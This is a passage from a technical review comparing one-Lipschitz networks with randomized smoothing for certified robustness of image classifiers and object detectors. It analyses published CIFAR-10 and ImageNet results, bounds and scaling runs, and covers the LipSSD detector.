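| 512 | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without generated data, the wider model gained 3.5 points of clean accuracy but lost 2.6 points of certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255. Hu and colleagues report that widening it further kept raising clean accuracy and lowering certified accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. This is hard to reconcile with the view that one-Lipschitz networks mainly underfit.

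Generated data helped most at large radii. For the model with 256 million parameters, it added 3.2 points of clean accuracy, and it raised certified accuracy by 6.0 points at 36/255 and 11.6 points at 108/255. Doubling the parameters then added 4.5 points of clean accuracy but only 0.9 points of certified accuracy at 108/255. In these experiments, width mostly improved clean accuracy and generated data mostly improved margins. The paper gives no scores for the largest model without generated data, so we can't tell exactly how much of that model's gains came from size and how much from data.

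At similar sizes and without generated data, newer designs have brought only small gains. LiResNet with CHORD layers certifies 69.8% at 36/255 with 83 million parameters, BRONet 70.6% with 68 million, and LipNeXt 71.2% with 64 million. AOL Large, from 2022, still beats all three at 108/255 because of its training loss.

A clean accuracy of 92.7% is close to the 94% of the small ordinary network in the principal-component experiment, although that network was trained only on real images. One-Lipschitz networks have therefore recovered much of the lost clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, at least when tuned to small radii. On CIFAR-100, the largest LipNeXt reaches 63.6%, while the pretrained classifier that filtered the generated images reaches 86%.

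### Clean accuracy under smoothing

Randomized smoothing has a similar trade-off, with the noise level σ in place of the offset. As described earlier, a higher σ allows larger radii but lowers clean accuracy. For CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues list the clean accuracy of the model used at each radius:

| Method | Radius 0.25 (%) | Radius 0.5 (%) | Radius 0.75 (%) | Radius 1.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
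| Smoothing, classifier trained on noise | 75.0 | 75.0 | 65.0 | 66.0 |
| Smoothing, custom denoiser | 72.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 44.0 |
| Smoothing, diffusion denoiser | 91.2 | 91.2 | 87.3 | 81.5 |
| One-Lipschitz LiResNet with CHORD layers | 87.0 | 74.3 | 70.0 | 68.1 |

The first three rows come from Cohen and colleagues, *Denoised Smoothing*, and Carlini and colleagues. Every method has lower clean accuracy at radius 1.0 than at radius 0.25. Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser has the highest clean accuracy at all four radii.

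Noise destroys some information that no base classifier can recover. The rest of the loss in clean accuracy depends on how well the base classifier uses what remains, and pretraining can improve this. A diffusion model trained at many noise levels has learned what images usually look like, so it can often reconstruct a recognizable picture from a noisy one. A classifier pretrained on a large image collection then receives something close to the clean images it was trained on. Neither network needs a small Lipschitz constant, so smoothing can use the best models available.

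One-Lipschitz networks can't reuse ordinary pretrained weights in this way. Dividing a pretrained network's scores by its Lipschitz constant would preserve its labels but leave almost no margin. So far, one-Lipschitz networks have gained outside knowledge mainly through the filter on the generated images they train on. They could instead be pretrained under the Lipschitz constraint from the start. Hu and colleagues list training LipNeXt on large collections of captioned images as future work.

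## Which method certifies more images at small radii, and which at large ones?

On CIFAR-10, the best randomized smoothing results have higher certified accuracy than the best one-Lipschitz results at every radius from 0.25 to 1.0. One-Lipschitz networks come close only at radii well below 0.25, where smoothing papers rarely report scores. Comparing the two methods takes some care because their papers use different radii, and the scores in one row of a results table often come from several models.

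### How certified accuracy falls with the radius

Brau and colleagues calculate the certified accuracy of a one-Lipschitz network at radius ε as the share of images with M > √2·ε, where M is the margin of the true class and is negative if the network misclassifies the image. Each correctly classified image is certified only at radii below its own M/√2, so certified accuracy falls gradually from clean accuracy as ε grows and reaches zero only at the largest M/√2 in the test set.

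Training determines how steeply certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, so the curves of two models can cross. Without generated data, the LipNeXt model with 256 million parameters leads AOL Large by 2.4 points at a radius of 72/255 but trails it by 5.7 points at 108/255. If both curves are roughly straight between these radii, they cross near 83/255, or 0.32.

The certified accuracies reported for the largest SLL network, an older Lipschitz model, have changed since publication. At radius 108/255, Hu and colleagues' paper on CHORD layers lists 51.3%, while the LipNeXt paper lists 47.1%. Hu and colleagues had found that the public SLL code produced layers that were not Lipschitz, which may explain the lower figure.

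For a smoothed classifier, certifying radius r at noise level σ requires a lower bound on the top label's probability above Φ(r/σ). At radius 1.0, this threshold is 84.1% for σ = 1.0, 97.7% for σ = 0.5 and 99.997% for σ = 0.25. More noise lowers the threshold but makes each noisy copy harder to classify. Hedayatnia and colleagues give the resulting curves for their method on CIFAR-10, with certified accuracy in per cent:

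| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76.4 | 69.0 | 59.8 | 47.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 75.2 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 | 32.0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 54.0 | 49.0 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 36.0 | 27.2 |

The zeros come from the sampling limit, which is the largest radius that a given number of noisy copies can certify, so they don't show that the classifier is fragile at those radii. With the paper's 10,000 copies per image, the limit is 0.80, 1.60 and 3.20 at the three noise levels. On MNIST, one of the paper's own models with σ = 0.5 certifies 90.2% of images at radius 1.5 and none at 1.75. At the same noise level, the paper lists 69.5% at 1.75 for SmoothMix, a method that trains on mixtures of clean and adversarial images. A score above zero at 1.75 requires about 30,000 copies per image, so the two scores at that radius reflect different sample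 sizes and can't be compared.

### One row, several models

Papers on smoothing usually report the best score across noise levels for each radius. For ordinary diffusion-denoised smoothing with a fine-tuned classifier, Hedayatnia and colleagues report 69.6%, 57.0%, 48.8% and 42.8% at radii 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. The first two scores use σ = 0.25 and the last two use σ = 0.5. A model deployed with σ = 0.25 would score 43.0% at radius 0.75 and 0% at 1.0, while one deployed with σ = 0.5 would score 65.6% at radius 0.25.

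The Lipschitz scores that Hu and colleagues compare with smoothing must also come from a separate model for each radius, because the clean accuracy listed earlier falls from 87.0% at radius 0.25 to 68.1% at 1.0. The model for radius 0.25 has the same clean accuracy as their main CHORD model, which certifies 66.6% at 72/255 and 53.5% at 108/255. If the main model's curve kept falling at the same rate, it would reach about 46% at radius 0.5. The model they list for that radius certifies 52.2%, so tuning for 0.5 seems to have raised certified accuracy by about six points and lowered clean accuracy by 13.

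Scores chosen this way are suitable for comparing how many images models can certify when each is tuned for one radius, but they overstate what a single model achieves across all radii. Changing the target radius is also easier with smoothing. A user of denoised smoothing with a ready-made classifier only has to select another σ and the matching diffusion timestep, while a one-Lipschitz network has to be retrained.

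### The comparison by Hu and colleagues

Hu and colleagues describe their CIFAR-10 table as the first comparison between the two kinds of method. They conclude that their Lipschitz model outperforms several recent smoothing methods at some or all radii. Their certified accuracies, in per cent, are:

| Method | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
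| SmoothAdv, first entry | 67.4 | 57.6 | 47.8 | 38.3 |
| SmoothAdv, second entry | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |
| Consistency training | 68.8 | 58.1 | 48.5 | 37.8 |
| MACER | 71.0 | 59.0 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| DRT, an ensemble method | 70.4 | 60.2 | 50.5 | 39.8 |
| SmoothMix | 67.9 | 57.9 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Smoothing with a custom denoiser | 56.0 | 41.0 | 28.0 | 19.0 |
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
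| One-Lipschitz (LiResNet with CHORD layers) | 69.5 | 52.2 | 41.7 | 35.1 |

Of the nine smoothing entries, the Lipschitz model beats plain training on noise (2019) and the custom denoiser (2020) at all four radii. It beats three more only at radius 0.25, the first SmoothAdv entry by 2.1 points, SmoothMix by 1.6 and consistency training by 0.7. The remaining four beat it at every radius, so seven of the nine score higher from radius 0.5 upwards.

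The claim is therefore true as worded, but the Lipschitz model trails the best smoothing entry at each radius, by 9.8, 13.3, 10.2 and 4.7 points. Its lead over consistency training at radius 0.25 is also too small to mean much if the smoothing score comes from only a few hundred images.

The diffusion denoiser's lead shrinks from 9.8 points at radius 0.25 to 0.4 points at radius 1.0. But six other smoothing methods in the table beat it at radius 1.0, so these two rows alone don't show that Lipschitz networks are relatively better at large radii.

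### Newer smoothing results

The method of Hedayatnia and colleagues, which trains the classifier on the denoiser's worst errors, reaches 69.6%, 62.8%, 54.6% and 46.6% at the same four radii with a single model (σ = 0.5). It matches the Lipschitz model tuned for radius 0.25 at that radius, and leads the other three Lipschitz models by 10.6, 12.9 and 11.5 points. These leads are too large to be due to chance, even with only 500 test images.

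Dual randomized smoothing, which selects σ for each image, certifies fewer images at small radii than the Lipschitz models tuned for those radii. Sun and colleagues report certified accuracies of 57.5%, 45.3% and 34.2% at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, while the Lipschitz models reach 69.5%, 52.2% and 41.7%. The comparison somewhat favours the Lipschitz models, because the dual method must cover all radii with one system. The main CHORD model would be about level with the dual method at radius 0.5, by the estimate above.

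Sun and colleagues argue that no fixed σ performs well at both small and large radii. In their experiment with a ready-made classifier, σ = 0.25 is best at radius 0.5, σ = 0.5 is best at 0.75, and only σ = 1.0 certifies anything beyond 1.5. Their method's certified accuracy also depends on which noise levels it can select. When they removed σ = 1.0 from the options, certified accuracy rose from 41.3% to 48.4% at radius 0.5 and from 19.9% to 25.9% at radius 1.0, but fell to zero at radii of 1.75 and above.

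Classifier training seems to matter more than selecting σ for each image. In the results of Hedayatnia and colleagues, σ = 0.25 has almost no advantage over σ = 0.5, even at radius 0.25. Their model with a fixed σ of 1.0 beats the dual method at radius 0.5 and by wide margins at larger radii, with 27.2% against 6.7% at radius 2.0. The two papers use different classifiers and training schedules, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one choice.

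### Comparing at the same radius

Papers on Lipschitz networks usually report CIFAR-10 scores at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. Papers on smoothing usually start at 0.25 and go up in steps of 0.25, so the two sets have no radius in common. In the LipNeXt paper, Hu and colleagues give the widely used radii as 36/255 for Lipschitz methods and 1.0 for smoothing, which is about seven times as large.

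Certified accuracy can't increase as the radius grows, because a certificate at one radius also holds at every smaller radius. A model's scores at two radii therefore bound its score at any radius between them. For the largest LipNeXt model, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 must lie between 68.6% and 81.7%, its scores at 72/255 and 36/255. At 0.5 it can't exceed 55.8%, its score at 108/255.

Linear interpolation between LipNeXt's scores at the neighbouring radii gives 71.6% at radius 0.25. For the main CHORD model, the same method gives 69.2% from the scores at 36/255 and 72/255, slightly below the reported 69.5%. LipNeXt's score at 0.25 is therefore probably near 72%.

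The next table compares LipNeXt with diffusion-denoiser smoothing, which has the highest scores of any smoothing method at radii 0.25 and 0.5. The ends of each range are firm bounds, and figures marked "about" are straight-line estimates.

| Radius | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters (%) | Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.7 | 91.2 |
| 0.141 (36/255) | 81.7 | 79.3 to 91.2, about 85 |
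| 0.25 | 68.6 to 81.7, about 72 | 79.3 |
| 0.282 (72/255) | 68.6 | 65.5 to 79.3, about 78 |
| 0.424 (108/255) | 55.8 | 65.5 to 79.3, about 70 |
| 0.5 | at most 55.8, about 49 | 65.5 |

At radii of 0.424 and 0.5, smoothing leads LipNeXt by at least 9.7 points, whatever the exact shape of the curves. At 0.25 it probably leads by about seven points. The estimated lead at 36/255 is about three points, but the limits are wide enough that either method could be ahead. LipNeXt has the higher clean accuracy, so the two curves probably cross below 36/255.

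The upper limit of 55.8% at radius 0.5 applies only to the published LipNeXt model. Tuning a LipNeXt for that radius might add about six points, as estimated for the CHORD model. This would raise LipNeXt from about 49% to about 55%, still ten points below smoothing.

Smoothing could also be tuned for smaller radii. The model in the table has a sampling limit of at least 0.5, far more than a certificate at 36/255 requires. Noise with σ = 0.1 gives a limit of 0.32 with 10,000 copies and hides much less of the image, so it might certify more images at 36/255. None of these papers reports results for it on CIFAR-10 at that radius.

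The best published smoothing result beats the CHORD models by 13 points at radius 0.75 and by 11.5 at 1.0. Smoothing also leads at 0.25 and perhaps at 36/255, so the common view that Lipschitz networks suit small radii and smoothing suits large ones is only half right. That view may come partly from Lipschitz papers mostly reporting scores at small radii. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names both families as the state of the art for L2 perturbations and doesn't divide them by radius.

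The Lipschitz scores at radii 0.75 and 1.0 come from the older CHORD models, and the LipNeXt paper gives no CIFAR-10 results at those radii. A LipNeXt model trained for radius 1.0 would probably narrow the gap, but results from a model tuned for small radii don't show by how much.

### Differences in training data

The models in these tables were trained on different data. The CHORD and largest LipNeXt models were trained on filtered generated images as well as CIFAR-10. The diffusion-denoised entry used a classifier pretrained on a larger image dataset. MACER and consistency training used only CIFAR-10.

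Lipschitz networks compare less well with randomized smoothing when both are trained only on real CIFAR-10 images. Without generated data, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt certifies about 62% of images at radius 0.25, by the same straight-line estimate, while the smoothing methods Consistency training and MACER reach 68.8% and 71.0%. With generated data, the same LipNeXt reaches about 71%, so the extra images account for most of its recent progress at this radius.

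Pretraining explains less of the smoothing result. Carlini and colleagues reached 63.8% at radius 0.5 with a fine-tuned classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.5% for the pretrained one. Both figures are well above the CHORD model's 52.2%.

Model size doesn't explain the gap either. Sun and colleagues, who follow the set-up of Carlini and colleagues, use a denoiser with 50 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million. Together these have about a quarter as many parameters as the largest LipNeXt, although smoothing runs them thousands of times per image.

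### Could tighter certificates close the gap?

Certified accuracy may understate how robust a Lipschitz network really is. Hu and colleagues tested the main CHORD model with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks:

| Radius | Certified (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 78.1 | 82.3 | 4.2 |
| 72/255 | 66.6 | 76.4 | 9.8 |
| 108/255 | 53.5 | 69.6 | 16.1 |

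The difference grows with the radius, as it would if the margin shrank more slowly than the Lipschitz bound allows. AutoAttack accuracy at radius 108/255 is about the same as certified accuracy at 64/255 (0.25). The other two rows give similar ratios, so the certificates seem to cover a little over half the distance the attack needs. A stronger attack would raise that share.

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on certified accuracy, so even a perfect certificate could not put the CHORD model above its AutoAttack figures. The estimates for smoothing with a diffusion denoiser are about 85%, 78% and 70% at the same three radii, level with or slightly above those figures. Tighter certificates alone could therefore bring the CHORD model roughly level with smoothing, but probably not ahead of it.

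## Have one-Lipschitz models matched smoothing on ImageNet and other large tasks?

On ImageNet, one-Lipschitz networks are far behind smoothing. The best smoothing results certify more images at a radius of 0.5 than the largest published Lipschitz model classifies correctly with no perturbation. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so even a perfect certificate would leave that model behind smoothing. Tighter certificates might, however, let a Lipschitz network match smoothing on CIFAR-10.

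Papers that test Lipschitz models on ImageNet mostly keep the CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255, which is a weaker requirement on larger images. A perturbation of this length, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each colour value by about 0.09 on the 0–255 scale, compared with 0.65 on CIFAR-10.

### Lipschitz results from 2023 to 2026

Certified accuracy at 36/255 has risen by 6.2 points in three years:

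| Model | Parameters (millions) | Generated images | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 2023 | 86 | No | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| LiResNet++, 2024 | 83 | Yes | 49.0 | 38.3 |
| BRONet, 2025 | 86 | No | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet, 2025 | 86 | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 1,000 | No | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 2,000 | No | 57.0 | 41.2 |

Hu and colleagues describe LiResNet as the first network with fast deterministic certificates on ImageNet. Networks of orthogonal convolutions did not easily fit in memory at ImageNet's image size. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing has higher certified accuracy on ImageNet at the same radius, but argue for LiResNet because its certificates involve no sampling and it can certify all 50,000 validation images in less than a minute.

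LiResNet++ is a later version of LiResNet with CHORD layers. Nearly all of its gain over the original seems to come from training on generated images, since Lai and colleagues list 35.3% for LiResNet++ without them. The LiResNet++ paper claims better results than several smoothing methods, but on CIFAR-10 rather than ImageNet.

Lai and colleagues compared BRONet only with other Lipschitz networks. They started from the 35.3% model and changed one thing at a time. The logit annealing loss added 1.3 points, a pooling layer that preserves length added 0.5, and block reflector layers added 0.5. Two million generated images then added 3.1 points, more than the other three changes combined. The LiResNet paper did not use generated images on ImageNet because earlier work on adversarial training found they helped less there.

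In the LipNeXt paper, Hu and colleagues claim a gain over prior work of 3 points at radius 36/255 and 8 points at radius 1. At 36/255, LipNeXt is 3.6 points ahead of the best earlier model trained without generated images, but only 0.5 points ahead of BRONet trained with them, and it has 23 times as many parameters as BRONet. At radius 1, the gain is from 14.2% to 22.4%, but the only earlier model in the table at that radius is a LiResNet with 51 million parameters, about a fortieth of LipNeXt's size.

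Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius. The two-billion-parameter model for radius 1 has 41.0% clean accuracy, compared with 57.0% for the one for radius 36/255. So no single LipNeXt has both 57.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.

The LipNeXt paper also states in its introduction that the model outperforms state-of-the-art methods on ImageNet. Its results tables compare LipNeXt only with other Lipschitz models, and its abstract limits the ImageNet claim to "prior Lipschitz models", so the claim doesn't show that LipNeXt outperforms smoothing. The paper describes smoothing as requiring more computation and carrying a small risk of false certificates, but reports no results for it.

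### Smoothing at the same radii

The scores below are for smoothing with a diffusion denoiser, except in the last row. All are certified accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Test images | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, best σ for each radius | 1,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| The same method rerun by Sun and colleagues, σ = 0.5 | probably 500 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
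| Dual randomized smoothing | probably 500 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |
| Fine-tuned on random noise, rerun by Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 |
| Trained on the denoiser's worst errors | 100 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 |
| LipNeXt, two billion parameters, trained for radius 1 | – | 22.4 to 41.0 | 22.4 | at most 22.4 | at most 22.4 |

The middle rows come from two 2025 papers. Sun and colleagues don't give the size of their test set alongside these results, but all their ImageNet scores are multiples of 0.2, as they would be with 500 images.

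The two families don't have scores at all the same radii, but we can still compare them because certified accuracy can't rise as the radius grows. Carlini and colleagues certify 71.1% at radius 0.5, so the same model's certified accuracy is at least that high at every smaller radius. LipNeXt's certified accuracy can't exceed its clean accuracy of 57.0% at any radius. Smoothing therefore leads by at least 14 points everywhere from 0 to 0.5. At 36/255, where LipNeXt certifies 41.2%, the lead is at least 29.9 points.

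By the same reasoning, smoothing also certifies more images at radii between 0.5 and 1.0. Neither of the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt models can certify more than 41.2% at any radius above 36/255, while smoothing certifies 54.3% at radius 1.0. The difference at radius 1.0 is 31.9 percentage points.

Carlini and colleagues used σ = 0.25 for their score at radius 0.5 and σ = 0.5 for their score at 1.0, so the two scores come from different smoothed classifiers. In the rerun by Sun and colleagues, which used σ = 0.5 throughout, the method certifies 64.4% at radius 0.5, above LipNeXt's clean accuracy, and 52.4% at 1.0, above LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 36/255. A single smoothed classifier therefore beats both LipNeXt models on ImageNet at every radius up to 1.0, whereas on CIFAR-10 the curves of the two methods probably cross at a small radius.

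### How much the test subsets matter

With 1,000 test images, a score of 71.1% has a standard error of 1.4 points, and its lead of 14.1 points over LipNeXt's clean accuracy is about ten times that. With 500 images, the standard error is about 2.2 points, and the rerun's lead of 7.4 points is more than three times that. Dual randomized smoothing is only 3.6 points above LipNeXt's clean accuracy, which alone would be weak evidence, but its lead over LipNeXt's certified accuracy is much larger.

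The subsets matter more for ranking the smoothing methods against each other. Hedayatnia and colleagues measured their 74% on 100 images, which gives it a standard error of 4.4 points. At radius 0.5, their method beats fine-tuning on random noise by six points, a net difference of six images. A similar gain on 500 CIFAR-10 images makes a real improvement plausible, but 100 images are too few to show how large it is on ImageNet. It's also unclear whether their method is better than that of Carlini and colleagues, who got 71.1% with a larger classifier, a lower σ and different test images.

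Two groups reran the off-the-shelf version at σ = 0.5 and got results close to each other and to the original. Hedayatnia and colleagues obtained 62% at radius 0.5 and 54% at radius 1.0, while Sun and colleagues obtained 64.4% and 52.4%. The original score at radius 1.0 was 54.3%. A lucky choice of test images is therefore unlikely to explain smoothing's lead.

### Pretraining, size and computing time

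The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used had learned from data outside the usual ImageNet training set, while LipNeXt had not. This is an advantage for smoothing, but it explains only part of the gap. Carlini and colleagues also list earlier smoothing results without extra data:

| Method | Certified at 0.5 (%) | Certified at 1.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 49.0 | 37.0 |
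| Consistency training | 50.0 | 44.0 |
| SmoothMix | 50.0 | 43.0 |
| MACER | 57.0 | 43.0 |
| Boosting, an ensemble method | 57.0 | 44.6 |
| Smoothing with a custom denoiser | 33.0 | 14.0 |

At radius 0.5, the best of these smoothing methods certify 57.0% of images, which equals LipNeXt's clean accuracy. LipNeXt can't certify more than 41.2% at that radius, so smoothing leads by at least 15.8 points without extra data. At radius 1.0, the boosting method certifies almost exactly twice as many images as LipNeXt. Plain training on noise, a method from 2019, also beats LipNeXt at that radius, by 14.6 points.

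LipNeXt beats the custom denoiser of 2020 at radius 1.0, by 22.4% to 14.0%. So a Lipschitz model has overtaken a smoothing method on ImageNet, but only a weak one.

The Lipschitz side has the advantage in model size. The smoothing system of Carlini and colleagues has 857 million parameters, with 552 million in the denoiser and 305 million in the classifier. Hedayatnia and colleagues use the same denoiser with a classifier of 87 million parameters. The larger LipNeXt model has more than twice as many parameters as either system.

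One-Lipschitz models have a much larger advantage in computing time per image. Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds on an A100 GPU with batches of 32 images. If this is the time for a whole batch, certifying one image with 10,000 noisy copies takes about eight minutes, and the full validation set would take one GPU around 270 days. LiResNet needs less than a minute for the same set. LipNeXt is larger and therefore slower, but it also needs only one pass per image.

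In both papers, Hu and colleagues also object to smoothing's failure probability, α, and consider even a 0.1% rate of false certificates unacceptable for some security uses. The LiResNet paper incorrectly adds that the number of noisy copies rises exponentially as this rate falls. The number grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25 takes 301 unanimous votes at α = 0.001 and about twice as many, 601, when α is a thousand times smaller.

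Hu and colleagues also note that ImageNet makes certification hard for any method because it has many classes, some labels are wrong, and many photographs show several objects although only one label counts as correct. Smoothing is tested on the same classes and labels, so these problems can't explain why smoothing certifies so many more images.

### What LipNeXt's scaling runs show

Hu and colleagues tested how LipNeXt improves with size on a random selection of 400 ImageNet classes, training every network for radius 1. They varied the width (the number of channels), the depth (the number of layers), or both at a fixed budget of one billion parameters:

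| What varies | Depth | Width | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at 1.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 32 | 1,024 | 40.5 | 22.9 |
| Width | 32 | 1,456 | 43.5 | 24.5 |
| Width | 32 | 2,048 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| Width | 32 | 2,896 | 48.5 | 28.2 |
| Width | 32 | 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 |
| Depth | 8 | 2,048 | 30.7 | 22.4 |
| Depth | 16 | 2,048 | 43.5 | 24.7 |
| Depth | 32 | 2,048 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| Depth | 64 | 2,048 | 47.0 | 26.9 |
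| Depth | 128 | 2,048 | 47.5 | 26.8 |
| Both, fixed budget | 8 | 8,192 | 49.5 | 28.6 |
| Both, fixed budget | 16 | 5,792 | 50.4 | 29.2 |
| Both, fixed budget | 32 | 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 |
| Both, fixed budget | 64 | 2,896 | 51.2 | 29.6 |
| Both, fixed budget | 128 | 2,048 | 50.1 | 28.9 |

Each step in width roughly doubles the number of parameters, because the main weight matrices have as many rows and columns as there are channels. Certified accuracy rises by 1.6 to 2.0 points with each doubling, which supports the paper's claim that the gains don't saturate within the tested range. On CIFAR-10, however, widening the network without generated data lowered certified accuracy at larger radii. ImageNet has many more training images, which probably delays overfitting.

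The share of correctly classified images that the network can certify hardly changes with width, from 57% for the narrowest network to 58% for the widest. Larger networks thus certify more images mainly because they classify more images correctly.

The evidence on depth is less clear because the same network, with 128 layers and a width of 2,048, has a certified accuracy of 26.8% in the depth comparison and 28.9% in the fixed-budget comparison. This difference is larger than the gain from doubling the parameters. Depth stops helping after 64 layers if the lower score is right, but was still helping at 128 if the higher one is. The training settings may have differed between the two comparisons, in which case scores from one can't be compared with scores from the other.

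The clean accuracy of 30.7% at depth 8 also looks wrong. If it were correct, the network would certify 73% of the images it classifies correctly, while every other network in the table certifies between 56% and 58%. A value of 40.7% would fit much better. Neither problem affects the comparison of widths.

At the fixed budget, 32 layers gave the best result, but certified accuracy varied by only 1.4 points between 8 and 128 layers. The network's shape therefore seems to matter little compared with its size.

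Hu and colleagues did not run smoothing on the 400 classes, so these tables provide no direct evidence about it. The scores also aren't comparable with results on all 1,000 classes, where the billion-parameter network with 32 layers certifies only 21.1% of images, compared with 30.0% on the 400 classes.

The gains from size look small compared with the gap to smoothing. On all 1,000 classes, going from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy by 1.3 points at radius 1 and by 0.9 points at 36/255. Smoothing leads by 31.9 points at radius 1. At 1.3 points per doubling, closing that gap would take about 25 doublings, or more than 20 million times as many parameters. A linear trend shouldn't be expected to hold over such a range, but the estimate makes it implausible that size alone would close the gap.

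More data might help sooner. Hu and colleagues trained the ImageNet models without generated images, and all the scaling runs use the same 400 classes of real photographs. If LipNeXt gained as much from generated images as BRONet did, it would certify about 44% at 36/255, still well below the 57.0% that smoothing certifies at the larger radius of 0.5 without extra data. Pretraining on a much larger collection is the main difference in training between the best smoothing systems and LipNeXt, and the experiments don't show how much it would help LipNeXt.

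### Object detection and segmentation

On large images, one-Lipschitz models have come closest to matching smoothing in segmentation. In the Cityscapes comparison described earlier, the one-Lipschitz network came close to smoothing at a radius of 0.1 but fell further behind at 0.17.

Object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image, are harder to certify. A detector produces a varying number of boxes, each with class scores and coordinates, then drops boxes with low scores and removes overlapping duplicates. A certificate has to account for all these steps.

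In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the standard Single Shot MultiBox Detector (SSD) with orthogonal convolutions, GroupSort activations and L2-norm pooling. They left the part that predicts box coordinates unconstrained, because it's still unclear how well Lipschitz networks can predict such numbers. They also kept one pooling layer that can enlarge a perturbation by a factor of three. A second version, SLipSSD, rescales the outputs of its convolutions, which improves performance on clean images but raises the Lipschitz constant.

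LipSSD provides no certificates. Lébé and colleagues measure its robustness only by attacking it, so a stronger attack could lower any of the scores. They use mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds more of the true objects and makes fewer false detections. A detection counts as correct if it has the right label and the area its box shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

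They ran up to six attacks on each detector. Since an attacker can choose the most effective attack, the table gives the lowest score under any of them. LipFCOS applies the same approach to another detector, FCOS. Pascal VOC contains everyday objects in 20 classes, KITTI contains street scenes, and LARD contains simulated views of airport runways.

| Dataset and radius | Detector | Clean mAP (%) | Lowest mAP under attack (%) |
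|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, 3.0 | SSD | 78.7 | 0.0 |
| Pascal VOC, 3.0 | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.0 |
| Pascal VOC, 3.0 | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 |
| KITTI, 1.0 | SSD | 79.8 | 20.9 |
| KITTI, 1.0 | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 |
| KITTI, 1.0 | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 |
| KITTI, 1.0 | FCOS | 78.7 | 35.1 |
| KITTI, 1.0 | LipFCOS | 74.7 | 69.0 |
| LARD, 1.0 | SSD | 95.1 | 1.6 |
| LARD, 1.0 | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 15.4 |
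| LARD, 1.0 | LipSSD | 94.8 | 20.3 |
| LARD, 1.0 | FCOS | 96.5 | 2.2 |
| LARD, 1.0 | LipFCOS | 88.8 | 37.4 |

On KITTI and LARD, the Lipschitz versions of SSD keep nearly all of its clean performance and resist attacks much better. On Pascal VOC, LipSSD loses 22 points of clean mAP. Lébé and colleagues suspect that Pascal VOC requires larger models or a Lipschitz network pretrained on ImageNet.

The radii aren't comparable across datasets because the image sizes differ. Pascal VOC images are 300 × 300 pixels, so a perturbation of length 3.0 averages about 1.5 brightness levels per value. KITTI and LARD images are resized to 1024 × 1024, so a perturbation of length 1.0 averages only 0.14 levels. Even this small change reduces LipSSD's score on LARD from 94.8% to 20.3%. Runways are usually very small in the LARD images, which may make them easy to hide.

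Lébé and colleagues also combined the Lipschitz constraint with adversarial training and tested the result on Pascal VOC at radius 5.0. They report a gain of up to 15 points on attacks not used in training. The largest gain was on an attack that tries to change the labels of detected objects, where SLipSSD scored 53.7% and an ordinary SSD with the same adversarial training scored 38.4%. Under the most effective attack on each, the ordinary SSD scored slightly higher, at 15.1% compared with 13.2%. Without adversarial training, SLipSSD's score fell to 0.7%.

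None of these experiments includes smoothing. For certificates, Lébé and colleagues point to Median Smoothing, a 2020 method by Chiang and colleagues that certifies both the boxes and their labels within an L2 radius. It takes the median of the detector's outputs over noisy copies of the image, and Chiang and colleagues ran the detector 2,000 times per image. That may be too slow for a car or an aircraft, while LipSSD takes no longer to run than an ordinary SSD. Lébé and colleagues think Lipschitz detectors are a promising way to get faster certificates, but so far only the smoothed detector has a certificate.
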